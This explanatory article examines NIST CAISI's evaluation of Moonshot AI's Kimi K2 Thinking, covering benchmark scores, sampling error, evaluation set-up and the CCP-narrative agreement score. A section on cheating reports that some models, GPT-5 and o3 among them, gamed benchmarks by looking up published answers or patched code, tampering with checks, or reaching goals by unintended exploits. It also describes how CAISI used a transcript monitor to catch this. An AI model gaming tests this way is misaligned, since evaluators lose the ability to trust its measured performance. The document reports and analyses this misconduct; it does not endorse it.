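# CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking

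## What did CAISI evaluate, and why?

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested it that month. NIST published the results on 12 December as a short web page titled *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI concluded that, when released, the model was the most capable from any developer in the People's Republic of China (PRC), though behind the leading American models. It also found that the model's answers in Chinese were heavily censored and that it had been downloaded relatively little compared with other models of its kind.

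Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), run the model on their own hardware and modify it. An evaluator can therefore test it without the developer's permission, and copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides.

### CAISI's mandate

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, a Biden-era office inside NIST that studied AI risks and gave guidance on reducing them. NIST announced agreements under which the institute would work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research and suggest improvements to their models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national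 security" and promised they would no longer limit innovators.

The Department kept much of the old work. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Department also told it to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. In addition, CAISI was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave.

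Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the move as continuing a core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The Kimi evaluation partly supports both readings. CAISI still tested for security-relevant abilities such as hacking, but it framed the results largely as a measure of the gap between the United States and China.

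The White House added the instruction to test for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced as plain text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In a section on free speech and American values, the White House told CAISI to research frontier models (the most advanced of their time) from the PRC and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The instruction doesn't define a talking point or give a method for counting them, so CAISI had to decide both. A separate section on national security repeats the June tasks on capabilities, adoption and competition almost word for word.

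The motive was partly commercial and diplomatic. The White House argued in the same plan that open-weight models could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research and therefore have "geostrategic value". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, linked the instruction on CCP narratives to the growing popularity of Chinese models. A presentation by NIST (2026) still lists tracking competition with China among CAISI's five focus areas.

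CAISI first carried out the instruction on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the industry in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. The American models served as reference models, against which the DeepSeek models' scores could be compared. Lutnick declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Kimi page, ten weeks later, has no statement from the Secretary and a much drier tone.

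On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI then became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### The model

Moonshot released a base model, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking is the version that reasons at length before it answers. It has about one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). It uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which much of the network consists of 384 separate blocks, the experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a routing mechanism picks eight of these experts, and one shared expert processes every token. The computation per token is therefore closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the experts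 have to be kept in memory because the router could pick any of them.

To reduce that requirement, Moonshot stored the experts' weights as four-bit numbers (INT4). Rounding weights so coarsely usually harms a model that writes long chains of reasoning. To counter this, according to the launch post, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot applied the rounding during the last phase of training so that the model learned to work with the coarser numbers. Moonshot reported roughly double the generation speed and said that all its published scores came from the four-bit version.

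Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking for agentic tasks, which a model works through in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software around the model, called a scaffold, carries out each tool call and returns the result. The model reasons between calls, so it might search, read a page, reconsider, and then write and run code. Moonshot claimed that the model could make 200 to 300 calls in a row without human help, and gave the example of a PhD-level mathematics problem that took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use. Such long runs require a model to handle a lot of text, and Kimi K2 Thinking can take in 256,000 tokens at once.

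The licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. It lets people use, change and sell the model freely, but Moonshot added a clause about disclosure in large commercial products, so Willison called the licence "not quite open source". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggested that the clause may reflect a worry that American companies will build on cheap Chinese models without admitting it.

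### Why the model drew attention

At launch, Moonshot claimed records on several benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has thousands of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, it reported 44.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking with tools. It reported 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which Moonshot tested itself on the text-only questions. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online, it reported 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking, about twice the human baseline of 29.2%.

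These were Moonshot's figures for its own product, though it was fairly open about how it got them. It blocked the model's access to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and datasets, because the model might have found exam answers there. Without the block, the exam score rose to 51.3%. Some of the other records are harder to compare with ordinary use. According to All About Industries' *Kimi K2 Thinking*, experts at Hugging Face pointed out that many came from a "Heavy" mode, in which the model makes up to eight attempts in parallel and then combines them.

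Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reported two days after the model's release that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, had ranked it second in the world, behind GPT-5, and first among open models. That ranking alone would have been enough reason for CAISI, an American office with orders to track Chinese models, to evaluate it.

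Newspapers asked whether Kimi's release was a second "DeepSeek moment", but investors evidently thought not. Interconnect's *Kimi, Kimi on the Wall* contrasted it with January 2025, when shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. It reported that nothing similar followed Kimi's release, and that even the fall in shares of Alibaba, a main investor in Moonshot, had unrelated causes.

### What NIST published

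The brief evaluation consists of an introductory paragraph, three findings (on capability, censorship and adoption), a table and a chart. The table has scores on eight benchmarks in four domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific and general knowledge, and mathematics. It covers seven models: Kimi K2 Thinking, three from DeepSeek, and three American reference models (GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI). The chart compares five models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic by their "CCP alignment score", CAISI's measure of the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers agree with.

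NIST refers readers to two sections of the DeepSeek report for its methods. It does not say on the Kimi page whether CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself or used a hosted copy, or whether it adjusted its scaffold or text-length limits for a model that Moonshot had trained to work through hundreds of tool calls. The scope is narrower than that of September's DeepSeek evaluation, which had 13 benchmarks for performance alone and a comparison of costs. The Kimi page has eight benchmarks, with no cost comparison or security test.

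NIST updated the page on 9 January 2026 without noting what it had changed, so readers can't tell whether the update affected a score, a sentence or only the layout. Anyone who quotes the evaluation should give both the original date and the date of the update.

### The adoption finding

CAISI's evidence on adoption is two comparisons of Hugging Face downloads. One month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Comparing the models at the same age is fair because older models have had more time to accumulate downloads. NIST gave no counts, but the ratios imply that gpt-oss had at least roughly twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month.

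Both are demanding comparisons. R1 made headlines worldwide, and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a good laptop. Kimi K2 Thinking is far too large for that, since its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists only data-centre processors as supported hardware, and Vast.ai, which rents out computing power, recommends eight NVIDIA H200 chips in its own *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Few people could download such a model just to try it. Size explains less of the gap with R1, which at 671 billion parameters was also far too large for a personal computer.

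More importantly, download counts miss most of the ways people use a model of this size. Moonshot offered Kimi K2 Thinking from the first day through its own website and through an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Cloud companies offered it too. Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking* documents one such service, which was running by mid-November. A cloud provider, or a company that builds products on a model, needs to download the weights only once to serve any number of customers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* mentions the coding tool Cursor, which used a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, as the base for its own Composer 2. Composer 2 users were in some sense using Kimi without having to download anything from Hugging Face.

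Volunteers compress large models to fit on smaller machines and share the copies under their own names. One such copy of this model is ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*. NIST does not state whether its figures include such copies or only Moonshot's original.

A count of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries on to many hosted models, would have filled part of this gap. CAISI included one in its earlier DeepSeek report. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. NIST published no such count for Kimi K2 Thinking. The download ratios are good evidence that the release did not set off a rush for the weights like the one that followed R1, but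 they are weak evidence of how many people used the model.

The download figures also tell us little about Chinese models in general. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, according to a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by the Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), urged policymakers to base their decisions on a "granular understanding of real-world deployment", which download counts can't provide. Despite the low figure, CAISI saw the release as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector", with more Chinese companies now building models at the open-weight frontier.

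Moonshot has since replaced the model several times. Kimi K2.5 was in use by March 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July, when CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of K3's cyber capabilities. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters, in October and promised to release its weights on 4 November.

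## How capable did CAISI find the model?

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but that it trailed leading American models on agentic tasks in cybersecurity and software engineering. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model in its September report. The table gives NIST's published scores for five of the seven models, as percentages of tasks solved. The first three benchmarks are agentic.

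| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software vulnerabilities | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Puzzles from hacking competitions | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in open-source software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
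| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Problems from a mock high-school mathematics olympiad qualifier | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4 both beat Kimi K2 Thinking on all three agentic benchmarks, with GPT-5 leading by 33.5 points on Cybench. Kimi beat Opus 4 on three of the other five benchmarks, GPQA and the two mathematics tests, with a 17.6-point lead on OTIS-AIME. It beat GPT-5 only on SMT 2025, by 1.3 points.

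Kimi's gains over DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI called modest, were uneven. Kimi gained 13.8 points on CVE-Bench and about 7 on each mathematics test, but only 1.4 on SWE-Bench Verified and none on Cybench. CAISI wrote that the improvement was modest "in particular" in cyber and mathematics, which is puzzling because those two domains had the three largest gains in the table. It may have meant that the improvement was concentrated there. MMLU-Pro is little help in judging the improvement, because all five models scored within five points of one another.

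CAISI also said Kimi improved on the previous best open-weight models. Kimi beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks, usually by a wide margin, but trailed it by 9.5 points on Cybench.

The table is weaker evidence that Kimi was the best Chinese model, because the only Chinese competitors in it come from DeepSeek. CAISI included an Alibaba model in its censorship chart but published no capability scores for it. The table also omits DeepSeek-V3.2, which Moonshot AI had used as a comparison in its launch post. The Artificial Analysis ranking makes the claim more believable, because it placed Kimi first among a wider range of open models.

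### Sampling error

NIST published no error bars with these scores, and some of the benchmarks are small. Cybench has 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 points. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For Kimi's 40% on Cybench, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or nearly 8 points.

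The difference between two such scores is even less certain, with a standard error of about 11 points. gpt-oss leads Kimi by 9.5 points, which is less than one standard error and therefore weak evidence that gpt-oss is better at these puzzles. GPT-5's lead over Kimi is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a later Chinese open-weight model, gives task counts for the other benchmarks, with 58 problems in SMT 2025, 30 in OTIS-AIME and 489 in SWE-Bench Verified. One SMT problem is worth 1.7 points, so Kimi beat GPT-5 by less than one problem. On OTIS-AIME, it beat DeepSeek V3.1 by two problems. The standard error on SWE-Bench Verified is about 2 points, so Opus 4's 10.5-point lead is very unlikely to be noise, but Kimi's 1.4-point gain over DeepSeek V3.1 could easily be.

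The largest gain in the table, Kimi's 13.8 points over DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench, is also one of the least certain. CAISI showed results for 15 CVE-Bench tasks in a study of cheating published in November 2025. If Kimi was tested on the same 15, the gain amounts to about two tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about 18 points.

These calculations are rough. CAISI evidently ran some tasks more than once, since GPT-5's score of 73.5% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 40. Repeated runs average out some of a model's inconsistency, but they don't add tasks to the set. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since all the models faced the same tasks, but NIST didn't publish the per-task results.

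Kimi tied with DeepSeek V3.1 on one benchmark and beat it on the other seven. If the two models were equally good and each of those seven differences were a coin toss, Kimi would win all seven only once in 128 times. Kimi was very probably the better model, but the size of any one difference is weaker evidence than their shared direction, so we can't tell from the table how much better it was.

### How CAISI ran the agentic tests

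A test such as GPQA only requires the model to answer questions, but its score on an agentic benchmark also depends on the scaffold, the tools it gets and how long it may keep trying. NIST's page on Kimi doesn't give these details. CAISI described its set-up more fully in 2026 for later models, which suggests how it usually runs these tests, but it may have tested Kimi differently.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect, the open-source testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The scaffold uses ReAct, a simple pattern that alternates reasoning with tool calls. CAISI downloaded the weights of Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that the developers' hosted versions might give different results.

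CAISI also set a token budget for each task. It counted in "weighted tokens", which are the sum of three quantities:

- every token the model writes, at full weight
- every new token it reads, at 23%
- every token it reads in total, including text it has already seen, at 2%

The last item matters because a model rereads the whole history of the task at each step. If a model writes 1,000 tokens per step and receives 1,000 new ones from its tools, then after 50 steps it has written 50,000 tokens and read about 2.5 million, 50,000 of them new. That comes to 111,500 weighted tokens. After 100 steps the weighted total is 323,000, nearly three times as many for twice the steps. The weights are close to commercial pricing, in which output costs the most and repeated input the least.

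CAISI's 2026 evaluations, including that of the later model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified. The DeepSeek report cites the September 2025 report for the definition of weighted tokens, so CAISI had the method before it tested Kimi and probably used it, though not necessarily with the same budget.

A budget of this kind could have held Kimi back more than its competitors. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* reports that Kimi used 140 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of tests, more than any other model the firm had tried. A version of GPT-5 specialised for coding used 77 million. A model that uses more tokens reaches a fixed limit sooner, and Moonshot had trained Kimi for runs of hundreds of tool calls. NIST didn't publish how many of Kimi's attempts ran out of budget, so it is unclear whether the model lost points this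 way. There is still good reason to set a budget, since without one a model could score higher by using more computing. But a score under a budget measures what a model achieves within that limit, which may be well short of the most it can do.

Small choices in how a test is run can affect scores outside the agentic tests too. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used the developer's recommended prompt, which told the model how to format its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. Kimi's gains over DeepSeek V3.1 in mathematics are about that size.

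### Why Moonshot's scores were higher

On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 56.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking, while Moonshot AI had reported 71.3%. CAISI also measured a lower score for GPT-5, 63.0% compared with the OpenAI figure of 74.9% that Moonshot had listed. Most of Kimi's 15-point shortfall is therefore not specific to Kimi. GPT-5's lead over Kimi was 3.6 points in Moonshot's comparison and 6.8 in CAISI's, and the sampling error on CAISI's scores is large enough to account for the change.

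In a later note to its DeepSeek V4 Pro results, CAISI said its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), scaffolds and token budgets. For its own score, Moonshot used an in-house scaffold adapted from SWE-agent, an existing tool for coding agents. It also limited how much text two of the tools could take up, rewrote the system prompt to suit the tasks, and averaged the results of five runs.

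GPQA is a useful check on CAISI's set-up because it involves no scaffold. Moonshot's score, as listed by NVIDIA, was 84.5%, and CAISI's was 83.8%. A damaged copy of the model or bad settings would probably have lowered CAISI's GPQA score too. CAISI has since made this check routine, reproducing the developers' GPQA results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 to rule out errors in its set-up.

Moonshot's figure is closer to what the model can do with software built around it, while CAISI's is closer to what it does with a generic scaffold and a spending limit. For someone choosing a coding model, CAISI's scores are the better basis for comparing models, provided it tested them all the same way.

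### Agents that looked up the answers

In the month it evaluated Kimi, CAISI found that some models had cheated on its tests. It had built a tool that used language models to search old transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and staff checked the cases the tool flagged as successful cheating.

CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some Cybench puzzles by downloading published walkthroughs. In one case it searched the page for the answer's known opening letters and submitted what it found. OpenAI's o3 looked up newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair, where the bug had already been fixed. On CVE-Bench, several models, including Opus 4, achieved the required effect without using the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, took a server offline by flooding it with random data.

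Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. NIST found it in 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. On SWE-Bench Verified, the rate was 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for tampering with checks. These figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases.

The study did not include Kimi K2 Thinking, so its own record is unknown, but the study is relevant to the models it was compared with. CAISI identified three Cybench solutions that GPT-5 had found online. Even if all three came from a single run of 40 tasks, removing them would reduce GPT-5's 33.5-point lead by only 7.5 points. CVE-Bench is a greater concern because it has few tasks, and more than one model exploited loopholes in several of them.

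CAISI then decided to run coding tests offline and to restrict internet use in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites, as it explained in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote its prompts, which had not told models to avoid looking up Cybench answers. While reviewing other evaluators' transcripts, CAISI found that they had been running SWE-Bench Verified without internet access. CAISI's scores were lower than Moonshot's even though CAISI had given models internet access, so that access can't explain the gap.

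The change of rules may have made the comparison in the Kimi table uneven. The September scores that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 match those in the table once rounded, so CAISI probably reused its earlier results for the reference models. If it tested Kimi under the new rules, Kimi faced stricter conditions than the other models. NIST doesn't say which rules applied. The effect on SWE-Bench Verified would be tiny because models seldom cheated there.

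### The choice of reference models and benchmarks

By the time NIST published the evaluation, the American models it used for comparison were no longer the newest. Opus 4 dated from May 2025 and GPT-5 from August. Moonshot's launch post had listed the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. CAISI partly acknowledged this by writing that Kimi trailed "even older models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4". Newer American models would almost certainly have widened the gap, so the finding that Kimi trailed still holds, but the table doesn't show how far Kimi was behind the American frontier in December 2025.

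Critics raised a different objection to the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, which NIST published in May 2026. They said CAISI had relied on private benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders can't inspect. Two of the nine benchmarks were private or nearly so: CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language (PortBench) and a restricted set of abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2). These two contributed a good deal to the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, but 16 behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2.

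CAISI answered that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. It also had a reason to keep tasks private, because the answers to a public benchmark can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by remembering them. OpenAI, which had developed SWE-Bench Verified, gave up on it for this reason in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), calling it "increasingly contaminated". But contamination is only one possible explanation for the larger gap on PortBench. The two benchmarks also test different skills, and outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes without seeing the tasks.

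The complaint mostly doesn't apply to the Kimi evaluation, which used neither PortBench nor ARC-AGI-2. It does apply to CVE-Bench, because CAISI's version is not public and mixes some of the published tasks with private ones. But Kimi's largest gain over DeepSeek V3.1 was on CVE-Bench, so CAISI seems unlikely to have chosen it to make a Chinese model look bad. Without it, Kimi would still trail GPT-5 and Opus 4 on both remaining agentic benchmarks and match or beat DeepSeek V3.1 on everything. Contamination is a more serious concern for this table, since the other seven benchmarks are public.

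### The eight-month estimate

In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI not only reported scores but also estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. If one student passes an easy exam and another passes a hard one, their marks alone don't show who is better. Item response theory uses all the students' right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

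CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and 400 extra points of ability mean ten times the odds of solving it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. For a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

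CAISI converted the gap in points into months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and fitting a trend line to each country's models. The lag is the time between the American line reaching a given level and the Chinese line reaching it. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier.

The method reduces everything a model can do to one number, which hides differences between domains. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests in the evaluation but solved only 32% of the cyber tasks, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. Weighting the domains differently or choosing other benchmarks would give a different lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI's 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score doesn't cover this uncertainty.

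British estimates fall in a similar range, though they compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to put the overall gap at four to eight months. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in its own cyber tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and the gap was narrower for later models.

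NIST didn't estimate how many months Kimi K2 Thinking lagged behind the frontier, and its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't necessarily apply to Kimi. The table allows only a cruder estimate. Opus 4 was more than five months old when Kimi came out and still clearly beat it on SWE-Bench Verified, so Kimi was more than five months behind on that kind of work. On SMT 2025, Kimi matched GPT-5, which was then three months old.

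## How closely did the model's answers follow CCP narratives?

When asked in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on average with about 26% of the CCP talking points CAISI checked for, compared with 7% in English. NIST described the Spanish and Arabic results only as minimal. The Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1 and the most censored PRC model CAISI had tested. The evaluation's chart also covers the original R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and OpenAI's GPT-5, but NIST gave no figures for them in its text.

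Outside data support using R1-0528 as an example of heavy censorship. The China Media Project (2025), which researches Chinese media, cited figures from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released by then. The model consistently answered sensitive questions about China with template responses in the style of state media.

### How CAISI calculates the score

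CAISI asks each model open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. There were 190 in the DeepSeek evaluation, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and CAISI used a larger set for Kimi. Each question has a list of CCP talking points that an answer might repeat. A grader decides which of them the model's answer agrees with. If the answer to question *q* agrees with *a* of the *k* points listed for it, the score over *N* questions is

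score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*a*<sub>*q*</sub> / *k*<sub>*q*</sub>).

Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question (invented) | Talking points listed | Points the answer agrees with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989? | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| What is Taiwan's political status? | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| How does China treat Uyghurs in Xinjiang? | 3 | 0 (the model declines to answer) | 0% |

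The model's score is the average of the three shares, about 23%.

A model could therefore score 26% by repeating every CCP talking point on about a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, or by slanting every answer slightly, agreeing with about a quarter of the points on each question. NIST's single average would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show what share of the answers are propaganda.

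In September, NIST announced that DeepSeek models had echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) misreported this as four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses. Axios also described the questions as "politically sensitive", which is another reason not to treat the score as a rate for ordinary use, since CCP narratives will rarely come up when someone asks Kimi for help with a spreadsheet, for example.

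Sampling error is less of a problem here than with the small capability benchmarks. When each question's share lies between 0 and 1 and the average is *m*, the standard deviation can't exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)). For Kimi's Chinese score that limit is 0.44, so with at least 190 questions the standard error is at most 0.44/√190, or about 3 points. The 19-point gap between Chinese and English is about five times the largest possible standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be chance, provided that CAISI graded both languages by the same standard.

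### Who wrote the questions and graded the answers

NIST doesn't say on its Kimi page who wrote the questions or whether people or language models graded the answers. When it announced the DeepSeek report, NIST mentioned private benchmarks that CAISI had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but it didn't say whether the questions on China were among them.

The State and Commerce Departments had already built something similar. In July 2025, Reuters described a government memo about the work in a story that The Standard ran as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. Officials put standard lists of questions in Chinese and English to models including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1. They scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if so, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. One State Department official said the results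 might eventually be made public to raise the alarm about slanted AI tools. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's NIST, so it may have drawn on this work, but Reuters didn't mention CAISI.

The choice of grader matters because deciding whether an answer agrees with a CCP narrative takes judgement. "Beijing considers Taiwan part of China" accurately reports a position, whereas "Taiwan is part of China" adopts it. Many answers fall in between, for example by giving the official position first and at length, and the objections in a final sentence. A strict grader and a lenient one could score the same answers quite differently.

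Outsiders can't check how CAISI handled such cases because NIST didn't publish the questions, talking points or answers with the Kimi results. CAISI had a good reason to withhold the full list, as it did with its private capability benchmarks. But it could have released a few sample items and reported how often two graders agreed, without revealing the rest of the test.

### Why Kimi's score can't be compared with DeepSeek V3.1's

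In the September evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American reference models scored 2–3%, TechRepublic reported. CAISI has since added questions and talking points, and NIST warned that the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, so Kimi's 26% doesn't show that it follows the party line more than twice as closely as V3.1 in Chinese.

Adding questions on very sensitive subjects would raise most Chinese models' scores, and adding talking points that few answers contain would lower them. In the invented example, a fourth question on which the model agreed with every point would raise its score from 23% to 43% without any change in the model. Kimi's score can be compared only with those of the other four models in its chart, which don't include V3.1.

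Two of CAISI's later reports on Chinese models don't extend the series either. NIST's GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on CCP narratives, and its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking.

Kimi's score should be compared with that of an American model asked the same questions in the same language, rather than with zero, because the earlier American scores show that a model can agree with some CCP talking points even when its developer has no Chinese regulator to satisfy. Some of this agreement may be grading error, and some talking points may be partly true. Training data may also contribute. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper in *Nature* about how Chinese propaganda gets into the text that models learn from. The researchers warned that this separates propaganda from its source and makes it look objective. Fortune added that the evidence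 didn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models.

### Agreement and censorship

NIST called Kimi "highly censored in Chinese", but its score measures how closely the model's answers agree with CCP narratives. Censorship usually means keeping information from people, which a model can do without repeating any CCP talking points. In the invented example, the model that declined to discuss Xinjiang scored 0% on that question. Under NIST's definition, a model that refused every question would apparently score 0% overall, the best possible score.

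*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* directly measured how models withhold information. It put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each, and recorded refusals, answer length and completely inaccurate answers. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. That answer hides who he was, but it probably doesn't match any CCP talking point.

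Chinese regulators accept both refusals and answers within state-approved limits. To get approval for a public service, a company must submit a test set of 2,000 questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). Two models could satisfy the rules equally well but get very different scores from CAISI if one usually refused and the other usually repeated the official line. Scoring engagement and agreement separately, as the State and Commerce officials did, would have shown the difference.

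Counting only refusals would miss models that answer fluently but repeat propaganda. CAISI's measure detects these, but it could be combined with a control like the one in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which paired 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the CCP with matching Western ones. For example, it paired Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. On 29 of the 32, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not the Western one, which general caution about politics would not explain.

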